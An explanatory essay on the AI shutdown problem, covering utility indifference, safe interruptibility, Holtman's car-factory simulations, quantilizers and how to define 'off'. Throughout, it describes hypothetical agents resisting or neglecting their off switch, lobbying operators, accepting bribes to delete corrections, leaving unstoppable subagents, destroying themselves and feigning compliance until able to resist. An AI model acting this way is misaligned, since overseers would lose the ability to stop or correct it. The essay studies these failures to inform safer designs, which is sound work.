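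A simple remedy would be to penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues rejected this because the agent would still have a motive to resist and would search for ways to do so that the penalties didn't cover. They compared it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil. They wanted an agent with no reason to look for ways to resist.

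### The formula for indifference

Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action *a₁*, makes an observation *o* that includes whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a final action *a₂*. *Press* is the set of observations in which someone has pressed it. The combined utility function is

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if } o\notin Press\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if } o\in Press\end{cases}$$

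and the correction *f* is

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid O\notin Press;\,a_1]-E[U_S\mid O\in Press;\,a_1]$$

*E* is the expected value, given the action *a₁* and whether the press happens, and *O* is the observation, which the agent does not yet know. The *U_N* part of *f* is a bonus that compensates the agent for what it would have achieved without the press. The *U_S* part is a penalty that cancels whatever the agent expects to gain from the shutdown itself. For the gold miner, the bonus is 100 and the penalty is 10, so *f* is 90. Shutdown is then worth 10 + 90 = 100, as in Tyler's proposal.

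Soares and colleagues proved that some correction is necessary. If the reward for shutdown is too low, the agent will accept a loss to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to cause it. They also proved that the corrected agent shuts down properly after a press, because *f* is fixed by then and the agent can only increase its utility by doing better under *U_S*. Before the press, it won't give up any normal utility just to make the press more or less likely.

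### Why an indifferent agent neglects its switch

Suppose the radio link that the miner uses to halt its excavators is failing, and a repair would cost 1 kilogram of gold. If the miner skipped the repair and then received a stop order, the excavators would keep digging through the village. Let *U_S* be −1,000 for that outcome.

| | Repairs the link | Leaves it broken |
|---|---|---|
| Value of running on | 99 | 100 |
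| Value of shutdown before the correction | 10 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 99 − 10 = 89 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Value of shutdown after the correction | 99 | 100 |

The miner leaves the link broken because it then gets 100 instead of 99, whether or not the operators press the button. A more damaging shutdown brings a larger correction, so the damage never lowers the plan's score. Soares and colleagues proved that, in their model, the agent makes this choice no matter how small the saving or how great the damage. Their own example is an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site and won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey stop commands.

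This happens because, before the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like a *U_N*-maximiser that believes nobody will press it, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. Tyler's one-sentence version has the same problem, since a machine that values being on and being off equally loses nothing if the switch breaks. Designers can't just tell the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else, because it might use vast resources checking again and again that it could still shut down.

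Arbital credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with a similar argument about Armstrong's early version. The argument applies when the agent makes several decisions in a row. If the agent judges the future by today's correction, it will disagree with its later self, which will use a different one. If it takes the later corrections into account, those corrections compensate it for breaking the switch, and an agent that can rewrite itself won't keep its shutdown function.

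In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) applied indifference to agents that learn their values from people and so have a motive to manipulate what they are taught. According to Soares and colleagues, an agent built with his newer version of indifference no longer neglects the switch, but it acts as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

### Pressing the button to avoid bad news

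Planning as if nobody will press the button also distorts how the agent handles chance. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. But it could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Nobody else presses the button, so with the arm in place the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, and the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction makes the case where the button is pressed worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

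Although this is a worked example and not a theorem, as the result that the agent neglects the switch is, one counterexample is enough to show that the formula can violate the demand that the agent not cause a press. By the same reasoning, the agent would remove an arm that presses the button if a coin lands heads, which violates the demand that it not prevent a press.

Soares and colleagues argued informally that the consequences could be much worse outside the example. An agent might arrange to be shut down in all but the best outcomes and then take wild gambles. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to destructive acts after bad luck so that people would press it. If its operators tended to shut it down after what it regarded as very good news, it might try to change the operators. The researchers suggested that the agent should reason about what its actions cause and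 ignore what they merely indicate. They thought this might solve the problem with luck, but they considered the agent's neglect of the switch harder to fix.

Arbital describes other attempts that also have problems. In one, the agent gives normal work a fixed weight of 75% and shutdown 25%, regardless of how likely the button is to be pressed. If an asteroid is almost certain to hit Earth, the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes, and then plans as if this had reduced the chance of a strike to 25%.

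Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor looked for an action that is best under an assumed probability that the button will be pressed, and that also makes that probability correct. In the asteroid case, no such action may exist, because each choice changes the probability that justified it. Their full proposal has the agent ignore whatever causes the press, so it should have no reason to tie the button to the asteroid. But researchers suspected that the agent might then treat the actual world as nearly impossible.

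### Interruptions during learning

The agents in these formulas already know what their actions lead to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learning agents, which receive numerical rewards and learn by trial and error how to collect more of them. One example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. Another robot might learn to disable its off button.

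Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't permanently distort what it learns. Even after many of them, it should come to act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on how the agent updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, move the estimated value of an action towards these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

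Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, and *Q(s′, a′)* is the current estimate of what action *a′* is worth in that state. The factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. For *a′*, Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose digging on a ridge is worth 10 to the gold miner, but the operators often interrupt it there and make it drive home, which is worth 2. Travelling to the ridge earns nothing, and *γ* is 0.9. Q-learning moves the value of the trip towards 0.9 × 10 = 9 even when the operators interrupt. Sarsa moves that value towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 after each interruption, so a miner trained with Sarsa learns to stay away from the ridge.

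Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is that when people interrupt the agent, it updates its estimate with an action it might have chosen itself instead of the one they forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although no real computer could run such an agent.

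The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. This rules out irreversible acts, such as permanently destroying the switch. The proofs also don't cover interruptions the agent knows about in advance. If operators switch a robot off at two o'clock every night, they want it to put its work in order first, so it has to plan for the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong thought such interruptions might need a completely different solution.

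Arbital's more basic objection is that a superintelligent agent would probably understand that shutdown prevents it from achieving its goals, even if nobody had ever interrupted it. Q-learning is safe here because its calculations always assume that the agent will take the best available action, so it cannot predict an interruption. Press reports treated Orseau and Armstrong's paper as a general solution to the off-switch problem, but Arbital found no sign that the two researchers had claimed this.

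The result also depends on the training method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a test in which an agent has to pass through a corridor where people often interrupt it. The agent can take a longer route over a button that disables the interruptions, but a safely interruptible agent should ignore the button. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly towards higher reward, are not safely interruptible without modification, though a simple change sometimes helps. Developers use methods from this family to train language models, so the guarantee for Q-learning doesn't automatically apply to those models.

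### An agent that pays to keep its switch

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020, first released in 2019), Holtman claimed to meet all five demands from the 2015 paper. He simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol car production, and loses 2 points for each one after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. People will press the button at the end of step 6 unless the agent interferes. It can build 9 petrol cars in a step instead of 10 and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later or earlier press.

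Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect, and with enough influence it delayed the press until after the simulation ended. Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent lobbied for delay at 1.5 and for an earlier press at 2.5. Of the values he tried, only 2 stopped the lobbying, so a fixed value for being off has to be set very precisely. When the agent calculated the correction for itself at the moment of the press, it did not lobby at any level of influence he reported.

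The corrected agent still neglected what it would need after the press. In one run, it gave up production in step 6 to improve its assembly line, but the press came before it could use the improvement. In another, it would not build one petrol car fewer to preserve its ability to build electric cars, which it would need after the press.

Holtman's remedy was a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the agent could no longer perform acceptably after a press. The agent's compensation is based on an imagined future without a press, and the penalty counts there too, so it doesn't depend on when the press comes and gives the agent no reason to lobby. With this penalty, the agent gave up the one car. The gold miner would likewise give up 1 kilogram of gold to repair its radio link if leaving it broken triggered such a penalty.

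Holtman also argued that Soares and colleagues reached their pessimistic conclusion partly because they treated the utility function as unchangeable and outside the world. In his model, the agent's reward function is part of the world. The agent usually protects it, because a successor with a different reward function would tend to score lower on the current one.

But the agent can be bribed to give up this protection. In one simulation, a cat offered the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted its own correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then began to lobby. An extra penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warned that an even larger penalty might lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to guarding against unlikely accidents. Anyone who threatened to alter its reward function could also extort cars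 from it, even if the threat was not very credible.

The button also needs physical protection. If tampering didn't affect production, the agent was indifferent between tampering with the button and leaving it alone. If tampering raised production in that step by just 1%, the agent either pressed the button early or disabled it. Holtman therefore wanted engineers to make sure that tampering always took resources the agent could put to better use.

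Holtman's claim about subagents is his weakest. The penalty stopped the agent from building a petrol-car line that ignored stop orders, but it would not have stopped the agent from building a line that made only petrol engines, because the shutdown rewards counted finished cars. Holtman tried to fill this gap by assuming that advanced agents would usually prefer subagents they could stop and redirect, since their own plans might change. This is plausible for an agent with changing plans, but he did not prove it. In later work, he described an agent that meets all five demands and is still less corrigible than people would like.

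### Ranking safety above the task

Holtman's penalties are large but finite, so a large enough reward can outweigh them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead puts five utilities in strict order, with the ordinary task last. The agent first compares its options by the top-ranked utility and uses each lower one only to break ties. If keeping the off switch working ranks above mining gold, the miner won't accept control software that ignores stop orders, even if the software would help it mine an extra 50 kilograms.

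The paper's main theorem, which covers a single step, is that such an agent leaves the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged and pursues its task as well as the higher-ranked utilities allow. The paper also proves that being corrigible does not guarantee being beneficial, or vice versa. For example, a miner that always stops when told to may still do a lot of damage before anyone tells it to stop.

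Strict ranking could bring back the problem of preserving shutdown to the exclusion of everything else. If the miner can always make its shutdown slightly more reliable, and its top-ranked utility rewards every improvement, it will never start digging. Designers need safety goals that the agent can fully satisfy before it turns to its task.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method for turning any goal into a corrigible one. It claims that an agent with the transformed goal will obey the shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause a press, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. An extension covers new agents that the agent creates. Unlike some earlier proposals, the method also works for an agent that knows it exists, including one that learns without building an explicit model of the world. This makes it closer to how developers train agents, but training still has to make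 the agent pursue the transformed goal.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that nothing built into an agent can guarantee that it will stop. It recommends limiting the agent's permissions in advance and using external controls that don't need its cooperation. This conclusion is stronger than the 2015 proofs, which show that particular formulas fail. Soares and colleagues thought it possible that no simple combination of this kind would work, but they left the wider question open. Still, regulators can reasonably choose not to depend on an agent's cooperation when the positive results hold only in simplified models.

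### Can designers install the goal?

Tyler's plan depends on his assumption that designers can install any utility function they choose. Armstrong's proposal also requires access to the AI's utility function and the ability to change or check it. Soares and colleagues supplied their agent with a ready-made *U_S* and acknowledged that this was unrealistic.

Training a neural network doesn't give developers this kind of control. A network contains a very large number of numerical weights. During training, an automatic procedure scores the network's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody knows of a place in the weights where an engineer could set the value of being off or add the correction *f*.

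Developers do choose the training reward, so they could try to build the correction into it. For example, they could interrupt the gold miner in a simulator and give it the score it would have earned if it had kept running. This might keep it from learning that interruptions reduce its reward. But the developers would need a good estimate of that score. If their estimates were consistently too high, the miner would learn to seek interruptions, and if they were consistently too low, it would learn to avoid them.

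Even with a perfect estimate, a larger problem would remain, because the reward helps to shape the miner during training but doesn't have to become what the miner values afterwards. A miner that values being off as much as continuing to run could earn the same score as one that obeys only because resistance never worked in the simulator, or one that wants only gold and obeys to avoid correction until it is powerful enough to resist. Bostrom calls this last possibility a treacherous turn. All three might behave alike until resistance had a real chance of success.

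Armstrong hoped that people could check for indifference by comparing the average values of worlds with and without the explosion, using a simplified version of the AI's utility function. Developers usually have to infer these values from a neural network's choices. They can test whether the network gives up reward to avoid an interruption, as in the gridworld with the button. A miner that takes the longer route to the button fails the test, but one that ignores the button may be indifferent or may have recognised that it was being tested.

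Developers may not be able to correct a mistake later. Soares and colleagues pointed out that an agent can understand that its programmers meant to give it a different goal and still have no reason to accept the change, because it judges the change by its current goal. If training produces a miner that cares only about gold, the miner will have a motive to stop the developers from making it indifferent to being switched off.

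## Could doubts about the world keep the agent from stopping?

Suppose designers could give an agent any utility function, including one that rewards it for switching itself off at the right time. The agent would still have to judge whether that time had come, and it could never be completely certain. Omohundro's 2008 talk started a disagreement about whether this doubt could keep the agent running.

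### The machine that played one game

Omohundro wanted a system that was "smart but definitely harmless" and at first thought it would be trivial to design. His chess machine could run only on particular hardware, and was to play the world champion after a year and then turn itself off. Under its utility function, leaving that hardware or running past the year would be a terrible outcome.

Carl Shulman objects that a machine about to turn itself off may decide to investigate first, because it knows that its model of reality may be wrong and that it cannot correct any mistakes once it is off. The champion may have been an impostor, or the game may have taken place in a simulation. Time may work differently from how the machine thinks, so that a year has not passed.

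A very intelligent machine would find plenty to investigate. Omohundro mentioned dark matter and dark energy, which physicists do not understand, and quoted Lord Kelvin as saying in 1900 that physics was nearly complete, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. In the worst case, the machine might use up all the resources in the universe making sure it was time to stop.

The blog post *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks* (Peter, 2008) reports that Omohundro had largely stopped trying to create intelligent software because he worried about specifying its goals safely, and that Shulman's objection had contributed to this decision.

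Omohundro considered a repair, which was to give the machine no utility if the world is not as it believes. Let *ε* be the probability that the world is different. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

$$EU(a)=(1-\varepsilon)\,U(a\mid \text{world as believed})+\varepsilon\times 0$$

The second term is zero for every action, so the machine ranks its actions by the first term alone. It believes that the year is over and the game has been played, so it turns itself off.

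This removes Shulman's problem but creates another, because the machine now acts as if its picture of the world were certainly true, however large *ε* is. Omohundro compared this to the film *The Matrix*, in which people can choose between a pleasant simulation and an unpleasant reality. A machine that gets a lot of utility in one world and none in the other has no reason to learn that it is in the second, and it won't give up anything to find out. Omohundro found it "very odd" that a system's goals might affect how it updates its beliefs.

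The formula does not require the machine's beliefs to change. The machine can think its picture of the world is 90% likely to be wrong and still plan only for the 10% chance that it is right. The effect on its behaviour is just as worrying as if its beliefs had changed. Suppose the gold miner's designers have added a penalty for harming villagers, but one village is missing from its map. With Omohundro's repair, the miner has no reason to send out a scout to check for missing villages, because it assigns zero value to every outcome in which the map is wrong.

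### How large the stakes have to be

Tyler replied that doubts would not keep a correctly built agent running "unless it has good evidence for those doubts". Omohundro had assumed that switching off by mistake would be such a large loss that even a tiny doubt would keep the agent running. Tyler pointed out that the designers decide how large that loss is.

An inequality makes it possible to test this reply. Let *ε* now be the probability that the agent is wrong to think it should stop. If it is wrong, running on gains it *g* compared with stopping. If it is right, running on costs it *c*. The agent keeps running when

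$$\varepsilon\, g > (1-\varepsilon)\,c$$

If *ε* is one in a million, *g* must be about a million times as large as *c* for the agent to keep running. Suppose a game against the real champion is worth 1,000 to the chess machine and the penalty for running past the year is 10. If the chance that the champion was an impostor is one in a million, running on has an expected gain of 0.001 and an expected loss of about 10, so the machine stops. It would investigate only if that chance were at least about 1%.

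Designers can even choose the stakes so that doubt makes the agent stop sooner. Suppose the gold miner loses 1,000 if it is still running after six o'clock. Its clock reads five, and another hour of digging would be worth 10. If there is a 2% chance that the clock is an hour slow, digging for another hour has an expected loss of 20 and a gain of only about 10, so the miner switches itself off an hour early.

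Tyler's reply therefore works well for doubts about clocks and impostors, but less well if the agent's utility has no upper limit. According to Peter, Shulman's flaw involved a small chance that physics differs from how it appears. Under some strange physics, there might be vastly more gold to dig up than there seems to be. If the miner can imagine a second world that is half as likely as the first but holds three times as much gold, the second adds more to its expected utility. The value of *g* then depends on what the miner can imagine, and no fixed *c* is sure to outweigh it.

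The doubt may also be much larger than one in a million. Omohundro cited Bostrom's argument that, under certain assumptions, we are probably living in a simulation. If an agent accepted a 10% chance that it was in a simulation and should therefore not stop, *g* would need to be only nine times *c*. Tyler's exception for doubts backed by good evidence might then apply to the kind of agent he was discussing.

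### What equal utilities do to the doubt

Tyler's equal utilities for on and off remove the need to choose a value for *c* in advance. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that stopping is a mistake for the miner. Continuing to run is worth 1,000,000 if stopping is a mistake and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1. If being off were worth nothing, *g* would be 1,000,000 and *c* would be zero, and the miner would keep running.

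Under Tyler's rule, being off is worth 1. This lowers *g* to 999,999 and raises *c* to 1, and the two sides of the inequality become equal:

$$0.000001\times 999{,}999 = 0.999999\times 1$$

They are equal for any doubt and any finite payoffs, because the miner has already included its doubts in the value it gives to being off. (If the designers instead made on and off equal in each possible world separately, *g* and *c* would both be zero, which also gives a tie.)

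A machine that values being on and being off equally is good enough if a person is going to press the button, but Omohundro's chess machine has to turn itself off. With equal values it might do either, and if turning itself off took the slightest effort, it would stay on.

If designers added a small bonus for being off once the year is over, the machine might stop months early. An indifferent machine loses nothing by stopping, and there is always some chance that the year is already over, so stopping early would give it a small expected bonus.

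The rule also needs a definite value to copy. Suppose the miner thinks it has a 1/2 chance of finding 2 kilograms of gold, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite and the designers have no finite number to assign to being off.

Tyler argued that if agents did prefer a pleasant delusion, as in the *Matrix* problem, designers could make being off worth more to them than concluding that the world is an illusion. He also expected designers to build agents that value the real world much more than anything they could get in a simulation, which would make a delusion less tempting. But this would also give an agent more reason to investigate before switching off if it suspected it was in a simulation and thought it might find a way to affect the real world.

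### Counting paperclips for ever

Shulman's objection relies on a very large *g*, but an agent with modest stakes can also fail to stop if *c* is zero. Bostrom's example is an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips. In a passage quoted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argues that the AI would keep working after it reached a million, because a sensible agent would "never assign exactly zero probability" to the possibility that it has failed. The AI can always do something more to reduce that probability, such as building a huge computer to check its reasoning.

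Suppose the AI gets a utility of 1,000 for making exactly a million paperclips and zero otherwise. After its first count, there is a 1% chance of an undetected mistake. Each recount finds 90% of the mistakes that remain, and the AI corrects whatever it finds. The first recount raises its expected utility by 9, the second by 0.9 and the third by 0.09. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so if counting doesn't itself reduce utility, another recount always raises the AI's expected utility.

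A deadline helps a little. If the order is for a million paperclips by six tonight, nothing the AI does after six can change the result. But the AI has to be sure that six o'clock has passed, so Shulman's objection still applies. Giving the AI other goals would also make it stop recounting sooner, but it would then pursue those goals instead of switching off.

### Capping the utility and charging for activity

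*Superintelligence 12*, a post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, discusses how people could request ten paperclips without also asking the agent to use up the whole universe for slightly better odds of success. One possible answer is a bounded utility function, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be. If utilities run from 0 to 1,000, *g* cannot exceed 1,000, however strange the physics. With *c* at 10, a doubt below about 1% cannot keep the agent running. The bound also rules out infinite expected utilities.

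But the paperclip AI already has a bounded utility function, since its only possible scores are 0 and 1,000. It keeps counting forever because continuing doesn't lower its score. A cap on utility will stop the agent only if the designers also make its score fall the longer it runs.

They could do this by penalizing the agent for continued activity. If each recount carries a penalty of 0.5, the AI makes two recounts and stops, because the third would gain it only 0.09. The right penalty is hard to choose. If it is too low, the AI keeps counting for a long time, and if it is too high, the AI may deliver a batch that it never checked. An hourly penalty would also give the gold miner a reason to take the shortest route, even through a village.

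The designers also have to measure the activity, and an AI penalised for the electricity it uses in its own building may rent computers elsewhere. A broader approach is to penalise an agent for its overall effect on the world. Taylor et al. (2016) discuss a version that compares the world if the agent acts with the world if it follows a default policy, such as doing nothing. The main problem is that this penalty does not distinguish effects people want from those they do not. An agent told to build a house might build it and then keep the owner out, because living there would change the owner's life.

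### Trying less hard

Some researchers have looked for agents that put only a reasonable amount of effort into a task, which Taylor et al. call mild optimisation. The simplest version is an agent that is satisfied once it is, say, 95% sure of success. According to IEET, Bostrom doubted that this would be enough, because the AI might reach 95% by a method that people would not find sensible. Taylor et al. give the example of an AI told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and it could adopt that plan because it meets the requirement.

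Where the designers put the threshold also matters. If it is a line of code that halts the program at 95% confidence, an AI that can rewrite itself may delete the line because it interferes with the goal. If the threshold is part of the utility function, the AI is rewarded for being confident, and the easiest way to become confident may be to tamper with its own counter.

Jessica Taylor proposed a different approach, the quantilizer. People supply a trusted distribution, which gives the probability of each action under a process they consider safe, such as the choices of human workers. The agent ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top 1% of that distribution. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Taylor's example of the problem she wanted to solve, in which a maximiser tries to make money on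 the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

Restricting the choice to the top 1% makes each remaining action 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Suppose one in 100,000 of the plans that human paperclip makers would follow is disastrous. Even if all the disastrous plans are in the top 1%, the quantilizer has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking one. People almost never respond to an order for paperclips by covering the planet with counting computers, so the quantilizer is very unlikely to do so either, even if that plan has the best chance of success.

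*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a small test of this idea. Agents moved around a grid with one to four goal tiles worth 0.9 each and a faulty tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. After a million steps, the quantilising agents and ordinary Q-learning agents had collected similar apparent rewards. The quantilising agents had much higher true rewards, though their results varied widely. The experiment supports the basic idea, but a grid with one faulty tile is much simpler than a world in which an agent can invent new plans.

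A quantilizer is only as safe as its trusted distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses decision rules for power-seeking, including quantilizers that treat all options as equally likely, so choosing at random does not by itself provide protection. Taylor et al. consider the distribution the main difficulty, because random choices from it must be safe, while random choices from its top 1% must also be good enough to complete the task.

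Small risks also add up. A quantilizer with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster per choice would have about a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent choices. If it chooses one step at a time, it might still count paperclips for ever, because each recount looks normal. A careful clerk might well do one more recount, although no clerk would do a thousand. The agent could choose among complete plans instead, but then people would need a trusted distribution over those plans.

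*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that people would also be tempted to narrow the selection, because performance seems to improve as they do so, while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. For instance, the quantilizer might build an ordinary maximiser to check its paperclips, and the maximiser would keep counting them.

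## What has to stop before the agent counts as off?

Even if an agent shuts down without resisting, its designers have to decide which things make up the agent, what state counts as off, and whether its goals should cover what happens afterwards. For example, a quantilizer that has built a maximiser to check its paperclips can switch itself off on time while the maximiser keeps counting. Tyler expected this kind of problem, and described people who tell a machine to turn itself off and then face "an army of its minions and hired help" still working on its original task.

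### Where the agent ends

Tyler pointed to Richard Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype*, which argues that an animal's genes have effects outside its body, as when a beaver builds a dam. People usually think of a person as ending at the skin, but a machine can spread much further. The gold miner might run on a computer in the capital and keep a backup copy on another. It might also own fifty excavators, design a dozen robots and hire a haulage firm. Switching off the computer in the capital doesn't stop the backup, the excavators, the robots or the haulage firm.

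An agent can spread like this without planning to escape, because helpers make it more productive. But Tyler also noted that an agent that wants to avoid shutdown may distribute its sensors and machines widely, in case someone attacks its centre of operations. It may be hard to tell from the outside which motive an agent has.

Soares and colleagues ran into the same problem in their formal model. In its simplest version, the utility function that rewards shutdown depends only on the agent's final action, so the agent gets full utility if its original hardware turns off. Once the agent can build subagents, the function must also depend on the agent's earlier actions, such as whether it built a successor that nobody can shut down. An engineer therefore can't tell whether the agent is off by checking that one machine has shut down.

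Tyler suggested giving the agent a good sense of its own identity. It should count any machines it makes as "somatic tissue", like the cells of its body, and make sure they are switched off too. It shouldn't switch off contractors, but it should keep track of them and tell them to stop. The gold miner would shut down its copy and its robots, then phone the haulage firm.

This boundary can be too wide as well as too narrow. Suppose the miner built the pumps that now supply the village with water. If it treats every machine it ever made as part of its body, stopping will cut off the village's water. Contractors may also ignore the phone call. The haulage firm may have a signed contract to fulfil, or have hired drivers the miner has never heard of.

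### Why "do nothing" is a dangerous instruction

Even with a complete list of its parts and helpers, the agent needs a definition of "off". An obvious rule is that it must take no positive action after a set date, but Tyler saw that "positive action" is unclear. For example, if the miner has been pumping water out of a shaft where people are working, it isn't obvious whether switching off the pump counts as an action.

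Tyler was more worried that the agent would destroy itself to make sure it stayed off. Suppose the miner loses 1,000 if it is ever active after six o'clock, and there is a 1% chance that someone will restart it if it saves itself to disk. Saving itself then has an expected loss of 10, which it could avoid by blowing up its computers. His extreme example is a machine that uses a nuclear bomb. He added that people could not reprogram and restart a destroyed machine.

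Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* describes another way for an agent to make sure it stays off. Before shutting down, the agent builds a subagent that takes over all available matter to prevent anyone from reactivating the agent by accident. In both cases, the rule penalises any later activity, whoever causes it. If the rule covered only activity that the agent caused, a restart by an engineer would not be penalised, and the miner would have much less reason to prevent one.

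Designers can't avoid the problem by giving the agent a utility function that values all outcomes equally. Arbital points out that such a function doesn't single out any action, so the agent's internal systems might keep running and do something harmful. A proper shutdown function has to single out harmless behaviour. It should make a generally intelligent agent switch itself off and do nothing else, even if it could bring about any other outcome.

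In *Shutdown problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) divides the task into two parts. Designers need a utility function that really means "suspend yourself safely to disk", and they need an agent that lets people switch it to that function. The indifference formulas deal only with the second part. Yudkowsky also specifies that the agent must not leave behind a hidden copy of itself to pursue its previous goal.

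Physical work makes "off" harder to define. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that receives the shutdown signal while constructing a building. If it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. They also warn that an agent told to dispose of dangerous materials might do so in a way nobody intended.

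The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems "to a halt in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* objects that such requirements rarely define a safe state. It notes that anyone can stop an escalator with a red button, but operators have to shut down a process plant in sequence. It surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

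Tyler recommended "laboriously specifying" the off state. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) argues that shutdown is an easier goal to define than the plausible alternatives, and this seems right compared with defining everything people value. The miner's designers could list which loads to set down, which valves to close and which files to save. But the list would have to change whenever the miner took on a new kind of work, and a superintelligent agent might do that often.

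### Should the agent care what happens afterwards?

Suppose the miner will stop at six o'clock, and its designers have added a penalty of 1,000 for flooding the village. They can count gold and harm for all time or only until six:

$$U_{\text{all}}=\sum_{t}(g_t-h_t)\qquad\qquad U_{\text{six}}=\sum_{t\le 6}(g_t-h_t)$$

Here *g* is the gold dug in hour *t* and *h* is the penalty for harm in that hour. The miner has two decisions to make before six. It could build a robot that would dig 40 kilograms of gold after six, but the time spent building it would mean digging 2 kilograms less. It could also save 3 kilograms by holding back its waste water with a weak dam instead of a sound one, but the weak dam would burst at midnight and flood the village.

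| | Counts everything | Counts only until six |
|---|---|---|
| Building the robot | 40 − 2 = 38, so it builds the robot | −2, so it does not |
| Choosing the weak dam | 3 − 1,000 = −997, so it builds a sound dam | 3, so it builds the weak dam |

Tyler described this dilemma in general terms. An agent that cares about the world after its stop date has a reason to leave helpers behind to manage that world, and so to continue its operations when it is supposed to be off. If it doesn't care, it can leave its problems until after that date. His example is an agent that values nothing after 2100 and so doesn't take proper care over what its waste will do later. He compared this to a theory of ageing in which natural selection delays the effects of harmful genes until late in life.

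The designers could count gold only until six but count harm for all time. The miner would then build a sound dam and no digging robot. But if even the sound dam has a 1% chance of failing, a guard robot that prevents the failure is worth 10 to the miner. An agent that cares about anything after its stop date may have a reason to leave a helper behind.

Tyler noted that the dilemma arises only if the agent has some idea of when it will be switched off. If people can stop it whenever they like, its designers have no fixed date for ending the count of gold. A miner that counts all future gold then has a reason to build the robot as insurance against being stopped. If the count ends whenever people send the stop order, the miner loses credit for all the gold it would have dug later, so it again has a reason to resist unless the designers compensate it.

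### The quiescent state

To deal with helpers, Tyler proposed putting the agent into a quiescent state before switching it off. In this phase, its utility depends on not doing the things that used to earn it utility. He gave no formula, but one that fits his description is

$$U=\sum_{t\le q}g_t-k\sum_{t>q}d_t$$

where *q* is the time when the quiescent phase begins, *d* is the amount dug in hour *t* by the agent or anything it has set to work, and *k* is the penalty for each kilogram. Suppose the phase begins at five and *k* is 1. The robot would now cost the miner 2 kilograms to build and another 40 in penalties, so the miner doesn't build it. If it has already built one, it has a reason to switch it off. It also parks its excavators and tells its contractors to stop. When the operators cut the power at six, the miner is already doing nothing, and Tyler hoped that it would continue to do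 nothing.

The quiescent state rules out only the agent's earlier activities, so the miner can still send messages, close valves and set down its loads. The phase also gives the operators an hour to check whether everything has stopped. If trucks full of ore are still arriving at half past five, the miner has missed a helper, and the operators can have it find that helper before they cut the power.

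But an hour of inactivity reveals little about a robot that is due to start digging at midnight. It also doesn't address the weak dam, which could cause a flood without any further digging. Another of Tyler's precautions, not leaving the machine running too long without switching it off and inspecting it, might help with the dam, because an engineer walking around the site might notice the weakness. Tyler thought his precautions together would be "pretty effective", though they would not remove all risk.

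### Does every piece of code count?

In a 2009 forum discussion, someone objected that a stop button wouldn't stop other AIs that the original AI had created. Tyler replied by quoting his proposals for the quiescent state and the agent's identity. A critic found them very complicated and asked whether every piece of code the agent wrote would count as a minion, and whether the agent would have to erase ideas it had planted in people's minds. The critic also predicted that if the agent knew its utility function was going to change, it would erase its knowledge of its helpers beforehand so that it couldn't stop them afterwards.

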